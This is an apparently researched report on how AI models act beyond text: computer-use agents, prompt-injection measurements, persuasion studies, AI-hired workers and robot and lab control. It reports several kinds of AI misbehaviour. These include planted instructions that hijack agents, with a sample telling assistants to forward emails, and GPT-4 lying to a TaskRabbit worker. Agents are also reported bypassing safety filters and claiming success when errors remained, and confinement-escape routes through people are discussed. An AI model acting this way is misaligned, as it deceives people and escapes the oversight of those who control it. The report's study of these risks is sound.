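*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which examines the agent's actions as well as the result, found another problem that the result alone doesn't show. Claude Opus 5 sometimes took more than 50 steps unrelated to its current goal, though it still went on to complete everything. Such steps are only wasteful on a test machine, but on somebody's own computer they are clicks in live programs and could have real effects.

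### Noticing and correcting failed actions

Screenshots also give the model feedback. If a click misses a button, the next screenshot shows the same page, and the model can try again. In the heating example in the previous section, the model had only the tool's report that the heat was on. A screenshot of a control panel gives it a second source to check, although the panel may also not match conditions in the room.

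How much this helps depends on how often the model notices a failure. Suppose an action succeeds with probability *p*, and the model notices a share *d* of its failures and tries those again once. If the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, the success rate per step becomes

*p*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*

In the earlier retry example, with *p* = 0.9, the model detected every failure. If it detected only half of them, its success rate would be 0.945 per step and it would complete a ten-step task 57% of the time, compared with 35% without retries and 90% when it detects every failure.

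The evidence suggests that agents make limited use of this opportunity. In OSWorld 2.0, every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing errors. OSWorld 2.0 lists skipped checks, forgotten constraints, and guessing instead of asking among the main reasons for failure. These models came out before the autumn, and later ones score much higher, perhaps partly because they check their work better.

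More recent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the models reported 349 as done without mentioning any limitation. This shows that when an error remains, the agent's own report usually doesn't reveal it. The figures don't measure *d*, because a model loses no points for errors it notices and fixes.

Most of the errors also came from misreading the screen, which caused between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. For the three most accurate models, most of the losses came from two tasks that required following a drawn line. Looking again doesn't reliably fix these errors, since a model that misreads a number once may misread it again. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt. The formula above assumes that each retry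 has an independent chance of success, so it overestimates the chance of success here.

Timing is another problem, because a screenshot shows one moment and the screen can change before the click arrives. Some tasks in OSWorld 2.0 test this, for example with a pop-up window that moves while the agent is making a booking. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) tests the underlying skill of understanding what changed on the screen after an action, and it scores single transitions instead of finished tasks.

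### Instructions planted in pages and pictures

Indirect prompt injection is possible because a model receives outsiders' text in the same context as its user's request. If a user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, one review could tell AI assistants to forward the reader's latest emails to some address. The model then has to work out which text has authority. The harness can label where each part came from, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will respect the labels.

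Pictures can contain such instructions too, and a model can read text in a photo that is too small or faint for a person to notice. A filter that searches only the text of a page will miss it. Attackers can also adjust pixels so that the resulting vectors push a model towards a chosen output, without any readable words in the picture. A computer-use agent is particularly exposed because its screenshots include whatever is on the screen, such as advertisements and other people's comments.

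In a chat without tools, a planted instruction can distort the answer, but any wider effect depends on what the user does with that answer. A browser agent can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Anthropic points out that an attacker who influences the agent can exploit all of these actions.

Most of the detailed measurements come from Anthropic and from Gray Swan, a security company that runs a prompt injection benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single strong attack in Gray Swan's test succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Some competing models had rates as high as 92%.

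If every attempt independently succeeded with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured 63% is well below 99%, so the model resisted some attacks much more consistently than others. Still, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection if the attacker can put the same text on thousands of pages.

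Anthropic also tested its browser extension with an attacker program that adapted its methods and had a hundred attempts in each environment. It reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards around the model, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. For the older Claude Sonnet 4, the improved safeguards reduced the rate from 13.8% to 2.0%. They thus made more difference than the choice between these two models.

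The figures for 2026 vary more. VentureBeat reported that attacks hijacked a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May, about 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. The older Opus 4.5 had a rate of 8.0%, so the two tests probably used different attacks or counted success differently. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July and said that, within agent safety, resistance to injection had improved most. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

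That is a large improvement, but zero successes in 129 scenarios don't prove a rate of zero. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as about 2.3% (the 95% upper limit, roughly 3 divided by 129). Real attackers also look for weaknesses the tests missed, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved.

Later models show that a single score can't measure how well a model resists prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, but adds that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that this weakness involves text that users paste in themselves. Pasted text arrives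 as part of the user's message, so the model has less basis for treating it as untrusted. An office worker who copies a supplier's email into a chat can therefore deliver an attack that might have failed on a web page.

Companies are hard to compare on prompt injection. VentureBeat's survey of safety documents found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 covered injection only through connectors to other services, and that Google's document for Gemini 3 gave no injection results. The rates above also cover browsing and tool use as a whole, so they don't show whether images are more dangerous than text.

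Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, scan incoming material for attacks, and have the agent ask the user before consequential actions. OpenAI also uses an automatic reviewer to check proposed actions. An operator can also remove one part of the lethal trifecta, for instance by denying an agent that reads public websites access to private email. This works even when the model follows planted instructions, because the attacker can only use access that the agent already has.

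### Hijacking and a model's own aims

An injection lets an outsider use a model's skill and access for the outsider's own aim. Even a model with excellent values may treat an attacker's sentence as its user's request. Most arguments for confinement concern a different danger, a system that pursues aims of its own and would not need a planted message to start. Keeping outside web pages and pictures away from a model protects it from injection but does nothing about aims that came from training.

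Some harmful actions fit neither description. The agent that exposed the access key was trying to do what its user wanted. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. Anthropic concluded that in these cases the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal.

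OpenAI tested a similar problem in computer use, on tasks it chose because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra caused bad outcomes in 2.4% of the tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0%. Switching on the automatic reviewer lowered these rates to 1.8% and 4.3%, so GPT-5.6 Sol still did worse with the reviewer than GPT-6 Astra did without it.

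## Acting through people

Zhu and Cai exclude ordinary chat systems from their review because these have "no external action path". That suits a review of software that acts, but it leaves out the reader, who may run the code in an answer, sign a petition or accept a job. Text-only models in daily use can therefore affect the world to some extent through their readers, and could do so before image input or plugins were added.

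How much a model can do through people depends on why they act on its words. A user may follow its advice because it looks like help with their own task. A persuasive conversation can change what someone believes or is willing to do. A hired worker does the job because they are paid. Without tools, a model can't hire anyone unless a user posts the job for it, but it can still advise and persuade.

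### Following advice

Programmers often act on a model's output within seconds. Suppose a developer asks for a script that draws a map, and the answer starts with a command to install a package, a bundle of ready-made code from a public registry. Sometimes the model has made up the package's name, and the command normally fails. But anyone with an email address can register a new package on PyPI or npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript. If an attacker has asked the model similar questions and already registered the invented name, the command installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

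In 2023 the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models recommended a package called huggingface-cli, which didn't exist, and uploaded an empty one under that name. It had over 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems download packages too, so the number of people who followed a chatbot's advice is unknown. But the instructions for a research project at Alibaba also included the wrong name.

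Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often newer models invent the names of software packages. He gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models, most of them released within the previous seven months. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist at the time, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. In a 2024 study with the same prompts, the average share of mentioned packages that did not exist was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in Churilov's test did about as well as the others. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registers one could reach users of several companies' products.

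Churilov then found that somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%, within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, which npm removed. He did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had earlier found and removed malware.

By these figures, roughly 30,000 of every million answers to programming questions would contain an invented name. If all invented names were equally common, about 330 of those answers would name a package that someone had since registered, and about 13 would name the one known to contain malware. The real risk could be much higher, because an attacker would choose the names that models invent most often. Some developers do check before installing, however, and by July 2026 nobody had reported an attack of this kind. Checking only that a package exists is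 not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small models running on users' own computers already belonged to low-quality squats or lookalikes.

In slopsquatting, the attacker has the harmful aim and the model has only made a mistake. A model with harmful aims of its own could put harmful code directly in its answer. This would also depend on people's habit of running code without reading it.

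People are less compliant when they already have a view. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) recruited 600 people, a quarter of them as advisers. The others decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with one of the advisers and some with nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed what people did with the money. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) had 400 people choose a pension portfolio and then see an AI recommendation. How far their final choice was from the recommendation depended mainly on how far their first choice had been, and giving reasons for the recommendation made no detectable difference. Few developers have a prior opinion about a package name, which may be why they resist that kind of advice so little.

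### Changing minds and changing actions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on a much larger scale, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. Packing the conversation with facts worked better than storytelling or moral appeals, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

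*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for hours and competed for cash. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching. Capping the length and speed of replies could therefore give an operator some protection against persuasion, though the capped AI was still as persuasive as the debaters.

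Changing people's opinions does not necessarily change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But across 15 combinations of model and prompt, there was practically no correlation (0.05) between how much a combination changed opinions and how many signatures it collected. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures.

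The models changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. So the models were better at getting sympathisers to act than at turning opponents into helpers. That may be enough for a system that needs only a few helpers, if it can find people who already agree with what it asks.

The actions in these experiments, such as signing a petition, took little effort. In the study with the debaters, participants in a separate test received a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. None of these experiments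 tested whether a model could talk a guard into releasing it, the scenario of the AI-box role-plays.

All the participants had also agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion outside such a conversation. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved them by 0.36 standard deviations.

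The tenfold gap has two parts. If *a* is the share of people whom the hidden instruction exposed to a persuasive conversation, and *e* is the average effect on those people, the effect on the whole group is

*a* × *e* = 0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035

which matches the measured figure apart from rounding. Since only about half the group was reached, exposure accounts for a factor of two. The other factor of five comes from the weakness of the effect on people who were reached. The chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income in such a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

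Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A determined company could go further than Velez and his co-authors, who kept the instruction restrained and did not train the models to persuade. But more frequent or forceful arguments would be easier to notice, and outsiders can look for them by sending a chatbot the same questions over time.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

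Users have already campaigned on behalf of a model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026 OpenAI announced that developers would lose access through the API as well.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) traces the protest to two motives. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, while others were attached to it as a companion. Taking away users' choice of model turned their complaints into a protest about fairness and autonomy. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) assigned 6,262 of the campaign's posts, about 11%, to the theme of collective action.

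These motives were the users' own, and a model can benefit from a campaign without requesting one. The protest kept GPT-4o available for longer, but not permanently. The case matters for confinement because switching a system off is the operator's last resort, and attached users can make that harder. A model that deliberately encouraged such attachment might get more help, but the campaign is not evidence that GPT-4o did so.

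### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known case of an AI hiring a person comes from the tests of GPT-4 before its release in 2023. OpenAI's system card describes it briefly. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker provided the solution. Headlines such as Boing Boing's *gpt 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) gave the impression that the model had done all this alone.

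ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center team that ran the test, later described how much its researchers did. They told the model in the prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs because it could not process images, and that its task was to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service. They supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The team had no browsing tool yet, so a researcher typed and clicked as the model's text specified, then described the resulting page to the model.

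The model wrote the job description and offered $20, and the worker soon created the account. But logging in required another CAPTCHA. The model proposed delegating this to another copy of itself, which could not have seen the puzzle either. A researcher replaced that step with a reminder that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot and entered the answer, but a second puzzle appeared. The worker then asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal the truth and should make up an excuse, and no researcher wrote that part. The worker solved the second puzzle, but the CAPTCHA expired before the model could submit the answer, and the researcher ended the test.

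So GPT-4 could brief a worker and deceive him when he became suspicious, but it had neither thought of hiring someone nor finished the job. Much of the manual help would be unnecessary today, because agents can now operate a browser themselves and a model with image input can at least look at the puzzle.

### RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people through an API or an MCP server. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly listed there on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through the API (52) or MCP (47). This is not a count of tasks posted by autonomous AI, because people can also use the API and MCP, and bots may have used the ordinary website. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests automation but doesn't show who chose the tasks.

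Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the abusive listings into six classes:

| Kind of abuse | Listings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Open Gmail and Google Voice accounts in bulk, $12–15 each |
| Impersonation | 4 | Attend job interviews as someone else, $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | Phone a public library and report its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account, $1 each for up to 500 people |
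| Getting past login checks | 1 | Help with one-time passcodes, $60 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link, $3–5 |

These add up to 35, but the same study counts 51 abusive listings in its test of screening rules, so the exact share is uncertain. Some tasks in these categories may also be innocent, such as the call to the library. This kind of abuse is older than AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site for hiring people, involved abuse.

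Most of the advertised work was probably never done. The listings had room for 12,049 workers. The study gives inconsistent figures for how many places were filled, but the highest would be about 2.4% of the total.

The market still looked thin at the end of May, when YeckehZaare examined 779 tasks for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026). RentAHuman had 778 of them, and two rival marketplaces had one between them. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the tasks. Only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, under 20 displayed names. Nearly half of the 779 tasks required physical action, 37% asked for a photo as proof, and 31% asked workers to prove their identity. Requiring proof helps requesters who cannot see the work, but it also gives workers a reason to turn the task down.

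### Shops run by AI

Project Vend tested a longer working relationship between a model and people. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. From the start, Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee, knowing that they were working for a model.

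The shop lost money. Customers talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost and told people to pay into an account it had made up. At one point it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. In a second phase later that year, newer models and stricter procedures largely ended the losses. But in another trial, reporters at the Wall Street Journal persuaded their newsroom's AI shopkeeper to give its stock away. The models in these trials are well behind those of late 2026, so the trials are weak evidence of how well an AI could run a shop now. They do show that the people through whom a model acts can also change what it does.

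### How people limit what a model can do through them

One argument that text alone is fairly harmless is that people are unreliable instruments. They refuse, ask questions, want money, report what they see and work slowly. Money, scale and the use of several unwitting helpers reduce some of these obstacles much more than others.

The TaskRabbit test ended because it was too slow. Hiring more people helps when they can work at the same time, as when 500 people follow the same account, but not when each step depends on the one before or when a single answer has to arrive before a puzzle expires.

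A model that asks more people for help is more likely to find one who agrees, just as a prompt injection is more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. If each of 300 people has a 1% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one agrees is 95%. But if each person also has an independent 1% chance of reporting the request, the chance that nobody reports it is only 5%. Asking many people therefore suits a plan that needs one willing person and can still succeed if the request is reported.

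A report also has to reach someone who acts on it. On RentAHuman, listings that openly asked for a hundred accounts with shared passwords stayed up, and 87 people applied for one of the bulk account jobs. This suggests that many people were not put off, though it doesn't show that they did the work. The marketplace could have caught much of this with simple screening. Seven rules that Mehta and Deshkumar tried flagged 52 listings, with one false alarm.

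Asking whether a client is an AI helps only if the worker can check the answer. The TaskRabbit worker asked and was lied to. RentAHuman's records labelled the poster as human in 300 of 303 listings, including every listing made through the API or MCP, so its workers had no reliable way to tell. We don't know how often workers would refuse a job if they knew an AI had posted it, because one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

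Payment is an obstacle for a system with no money of its own, and people supplied the funds in the TaskRabbit test and Project Vend. Payments also leave records. But if a model controls an account, the sums are small, with a median of $25 per worker on RentAHuman. A requester may also avoid paying. One of the researchers applied for a job by following an Instagram page, as the listing asked, and was neither accepted nor paid. Users who follow advice or sign a petition they support don't expect payment.

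Dividing a job among people who don't know its purpose could make them less likely to refuse or report it, because each part looks ordinary. In a hypothetical scenario from Mehta and Deshkumar, one worker opens accounts that a second uses in job interviews, and neither knows about the other. Dividing the work also adds points of failure, as extra steps do for an agent. If a job needs five helpers who are each 80% reliable, it succeeds only 33% of the time unless the system can detect failures and find replacements. Each helper also leaves a record of messages and payments that an investigator could later connect.

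## Operating robots, laboratories and other machines

A model that controls a robot arm avoids some of the obstacles it meets when acting through people because, unlike a hired worker, a robot arm can't refuse a job or report it. The model faces technical obstacles instead, because it still produces only text, which other software has to turn into movement.

### From text to movement

Suppose a model has to pick up a cup with a robot arm. The harness gives it a camera image, and the model outputs a position for the gripper, say 30 centimetres forward and 5 above the table. A program works out the angle each joint needs for the gripper to get there. A controller in the robot then drives each motor towards its angle. One common type sets the turning force, or torque, to

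τ = *a*(θ₀ − θ) − *b*ω

Here θ₀ is the target angle, θ is the angle that a sensor in the joint measures, and ω is how fast the joint is turning. Engineers choose the numbers *a* and *b*. The first term pushes harder the further the joint is from its target, and the second slows the joint so that it doesn't swing past. The controller repeats this calculation hundreds of times a second, while the model's text sets only θ₀. Once the arm has moved, the harness takes another picture and runs the model again, as after any other tool call.

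A model can also control a robot at other levels. It can write a program that then runs without the model. It can send short commands, such as "forward at half a metre per second", to a controller, a separate neural network trained to coordinate the robot's legs. Or it can replace the controller and output the joint torques itself.

SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022, used a language model only for planning. The model divided a task such as cleaning up a spill into steps, beginning with fetching a rag, and other software carried them out. The movements proved harder than the planning, as Williams explains in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026). In 2023 Google researchers further trained a language model with image input on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, turned a camera image and an instruction directly into gripper movements,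 which made it the first vision-language-action model, or VLA.

RT-2 still output a line of text, in which each whole number stood for one of 256 steps along or around an axis. A chat model and a VLA therefore differ more in what they have learned than in the form of their output. Developers of purpose-built robot models usually have a person operate the robot remotely through a task hundreds of times and train the model on the recordings, according to the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A chat model has not been trained on such recordings for the robot it is controlling.

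### Chat models at the controls

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested how well twelve general models could control robots without this training. Most of the robots were simulated, including a four-legged Unitree Go2, a humanoid and an arm in a kitchen. Normalised scores, averaged over robots and tasks, ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Scores depended as much on the robot and the method of control as on the model. The average excludes the navigation tests, in which the model steered the Go2 using a trained controller and Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100.

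In the kitchen tasks, success depended heavily on how the model was connected to the arm. When models chose every movement of the arm, the best one, Mythos Preview, finished 5.5% of tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, and many models finished none. The researchers then gave the models a cursor to move over the camera image and read off an object's name and distance. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32% without any change to the model or the arm.

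Models did much better still when a VLA proposed each movement and they could accept, edit or replace it. But every model did worse than the VLA alone, because the models overrode good proposals. On three new tasks, the VLA never succeeded by itself, but Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of them while supervising it. A chat model's supervision therefore helped most where the VLA lacked training.

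A few trials on a real Go2 revealed problems with vision and memory. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was out of the robot's way, walked the robot into it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until somebody stopped it. No model could steer the robot around a loop of office corridors.

Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as a general model, and users found that it could control robot arms unusually well. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports results on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for robots with two arms. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 attempts, a higher rate than any of 40 publicly listed robot models. GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.88% of the time with the same supporting software, so changing only the model made the whole system far more capable, as it had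 with software tools.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra alone, Astra correcting the vision-language-action model (VLA) π0.5, and π0.5 alone. Each figure below comes from about 50 simulated attempts, except the 16% for π0.5 alone, which is estimated from published results.

| Test | Astra alone | Astra correcting the VLA | VLA alone |
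|---|---|---|---|
| Ten two-arm tasks from RoboDojo (success) | 26% | 48% | 16% |
| Ten one-arm tasks, mostly picking and placing (success) | 98% | 92% | 36% |
| Ten tasks with robotic hands (score out of 100, with partial credit) | 16.6 | 61.6 | 44.2 |

In the first test, the VLA supplied 86% of the movements that the combined system carried out, and Astra supplied the rest. The VLA had learned how to fold cloth and keep hold of things, while Astra could notice when the VLA was reaching for the wrong object. In the second test, the VLA had no training on the tasks, so its proposals gave Astra little help. Controlling the fingers remained difficult. When Astra closed them all at once, it could push the object away, and in one case it reported success when an egg that should have been upright was lying on its side.

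Results on a real two-arm robot also depended on how the model was connected to it. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports that GPT-6 Astra selected an object successfully in 90% of attempts when it controlled the arms from camera images, compared with 30% for a classical control program. On an easier test, Astra succeeded only 25% of the time when it had to pick ready-made movements from text descriptions. Restricting a model to a short list of commands can limit the harm it does, but here it also made the model much less useful.

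XDOF, a robotics company, tests models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots and repeats each task 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts.

A humanoid robot has to walk and use two hands as well. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of these 100 attempts, Claude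 Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

Results varied sharply between tasks, so the average of 61 doesn't mean that the robot could do 61% of a household's chores. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All the models reached the goal in every test of plain walking. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. No laundry ended up in the washing machine with any model.

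Some failures happen because the harness gives the model too little information. In RoboColiseum, another simulated test, researchers removed one kind of information at a time. Without reports of how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% and the average task took 58 minutes instead of 33, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. A model that placed blocks correctly in all four layouts managed only two without a record of its earlier actions, and repeated the same failed attempt in the others. All four chat models in the main comparison did worse than a purpose-built robot model at complex movements such as opening doors and pouring.

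Progress since September has been much faster than before. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the share of tasks across five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in three months. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 drove the recent rise, and language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system designed for robots. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

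### A purpose-built system in a car factory

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model of the same name, which Google DeepMind calls its most capable VLA. DeepMind tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot took metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the overall job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. SayCan has the same division between planning and movement.

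*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) points out that DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts, how long each took or how fast the line was moving. It is also unclear whether the 96% refers to single brackets or whole containers. If it refers to brackets and errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of 20 without a mistake only about 44% of the time (0.96²⁰).

The factory's 96% is the result of practice at a single job with known parts, while GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% is an average over ten jobs in unfamiliar rooms. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also had uneven results in the laboratory, where it closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging cup in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Its predecessor had never managed the lid or the dustpan.

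### Connecting a machine

Before a model can control a machine, someone has to connect the two, and this can take longer than the task itself. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly split eight employees with little experience of robots into two teams of four. Each team had a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first by controlling it manually and then with software the team wrote. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, while the other completed six, and it took about half as long on the tasks both teams completed.

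Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and getting data from its sensors. The team without Claude trusted a wrong claim online, gave up on the easiest method and had no connection by lunch, so the organisers gave that team a hint. The exact speed-up means little because there were only two small teams, both drawn from Anthropic's staff. The experiment also measured how much Claude helped people, not what a model can do alone. But it suggests that models can't operate some machines only because nobody has yet done the tedious work of connecting them, and that models are good at this work.

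The Claude team also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. The team itself made the arithmetic mistake, but nothing in the program or the robot checked whether the path was clear.

In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which is meant to cut the time it takes to connect a device from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Each device gets a driver, software that accepts the same few commands for any machine. A "read" command might get the temperature of an incubator, and a "write" command might set it. The owner adds facts that the device's code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm, by typing them in or answering an agent's questions. The driver then produces a file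 that lists what the device measures, what a user can adjust and which safety limits apply. A model that has never operated the device can work from this file.

The commands divide into read and write access, but reading can also physically change the sample. Taking a microscope image can mean shining a laser on the sample, which gradually fades the dyes that make it visible. An agent with only read access could therefore still spoil an experiment by taking too many images.

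MHS also works with models from other companies. An agent can reach the devices through MCP, a command line or code. For a long or fast job, the agent can combine commands into a program and leave the devices to run it. QuEra, which builds quantum computers, has published the most detailed results of this approach.

QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how the company gave Claude control of a test system worth about $700,000 to develop a way of restoring a laser's frequency after a disturbance. QuEra's computers need lasers that hold an exact frequency, but a disturbed laser can settle on a neighbouring one and look stable. An expert would take five to ten minutes to restore it, sometimes after driving to the laboratory at night. A team had spent two to three weeks writing a recovery program, but it could handle only the faults they had thought of. Claude proposed a recovery method,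 tried it on the laser, read the instruments and revised its program, while people reviewed every step. More than once, the laser specialist supervising the work stopped Claude from pursuing a plausible but wrong idea.

The researchers then caused seven kinds of fault, a hundred times each, without telling the program which one had occurred. The program restored the laser in 695 of 700 trials, or 99.3%. It took between one and fourteen seconds and never reported a wrong frequency as a success. During the same weeks, the laser jumped 43 times by itself, and the program recovered it every time. These accidental faults are useful evidence because nobody selected them, though there were few of them.

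The 99.3% figure is for the finished program, which Claude wrote but played no part in running. The program contains no language model. In a second project, Claude took part in the operation itself, adjusting twelve settings that keep the laser steady. Before this, an unattended laser lost its frequency 1.6 times an hour, which would be about 30 times in 19 hours. With Claude's settings, it never lost its frequency in a test of roughly 19 hours.

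### Automated laboratories

Language models were running chemistry equipment before there was a standard for doing so. In 2023 Coscientist, a GPT-4 system from Carnegie Mellon University, looked up two well-known reactions and wrote code for a liquid-handling robot to carry them out, although people moved the plates between machines. ChemCrow, also from 2023, gave GPT-4 a set of chemistry tools and used a remote robotic laboratory to make an insect repellent and three catalysts.

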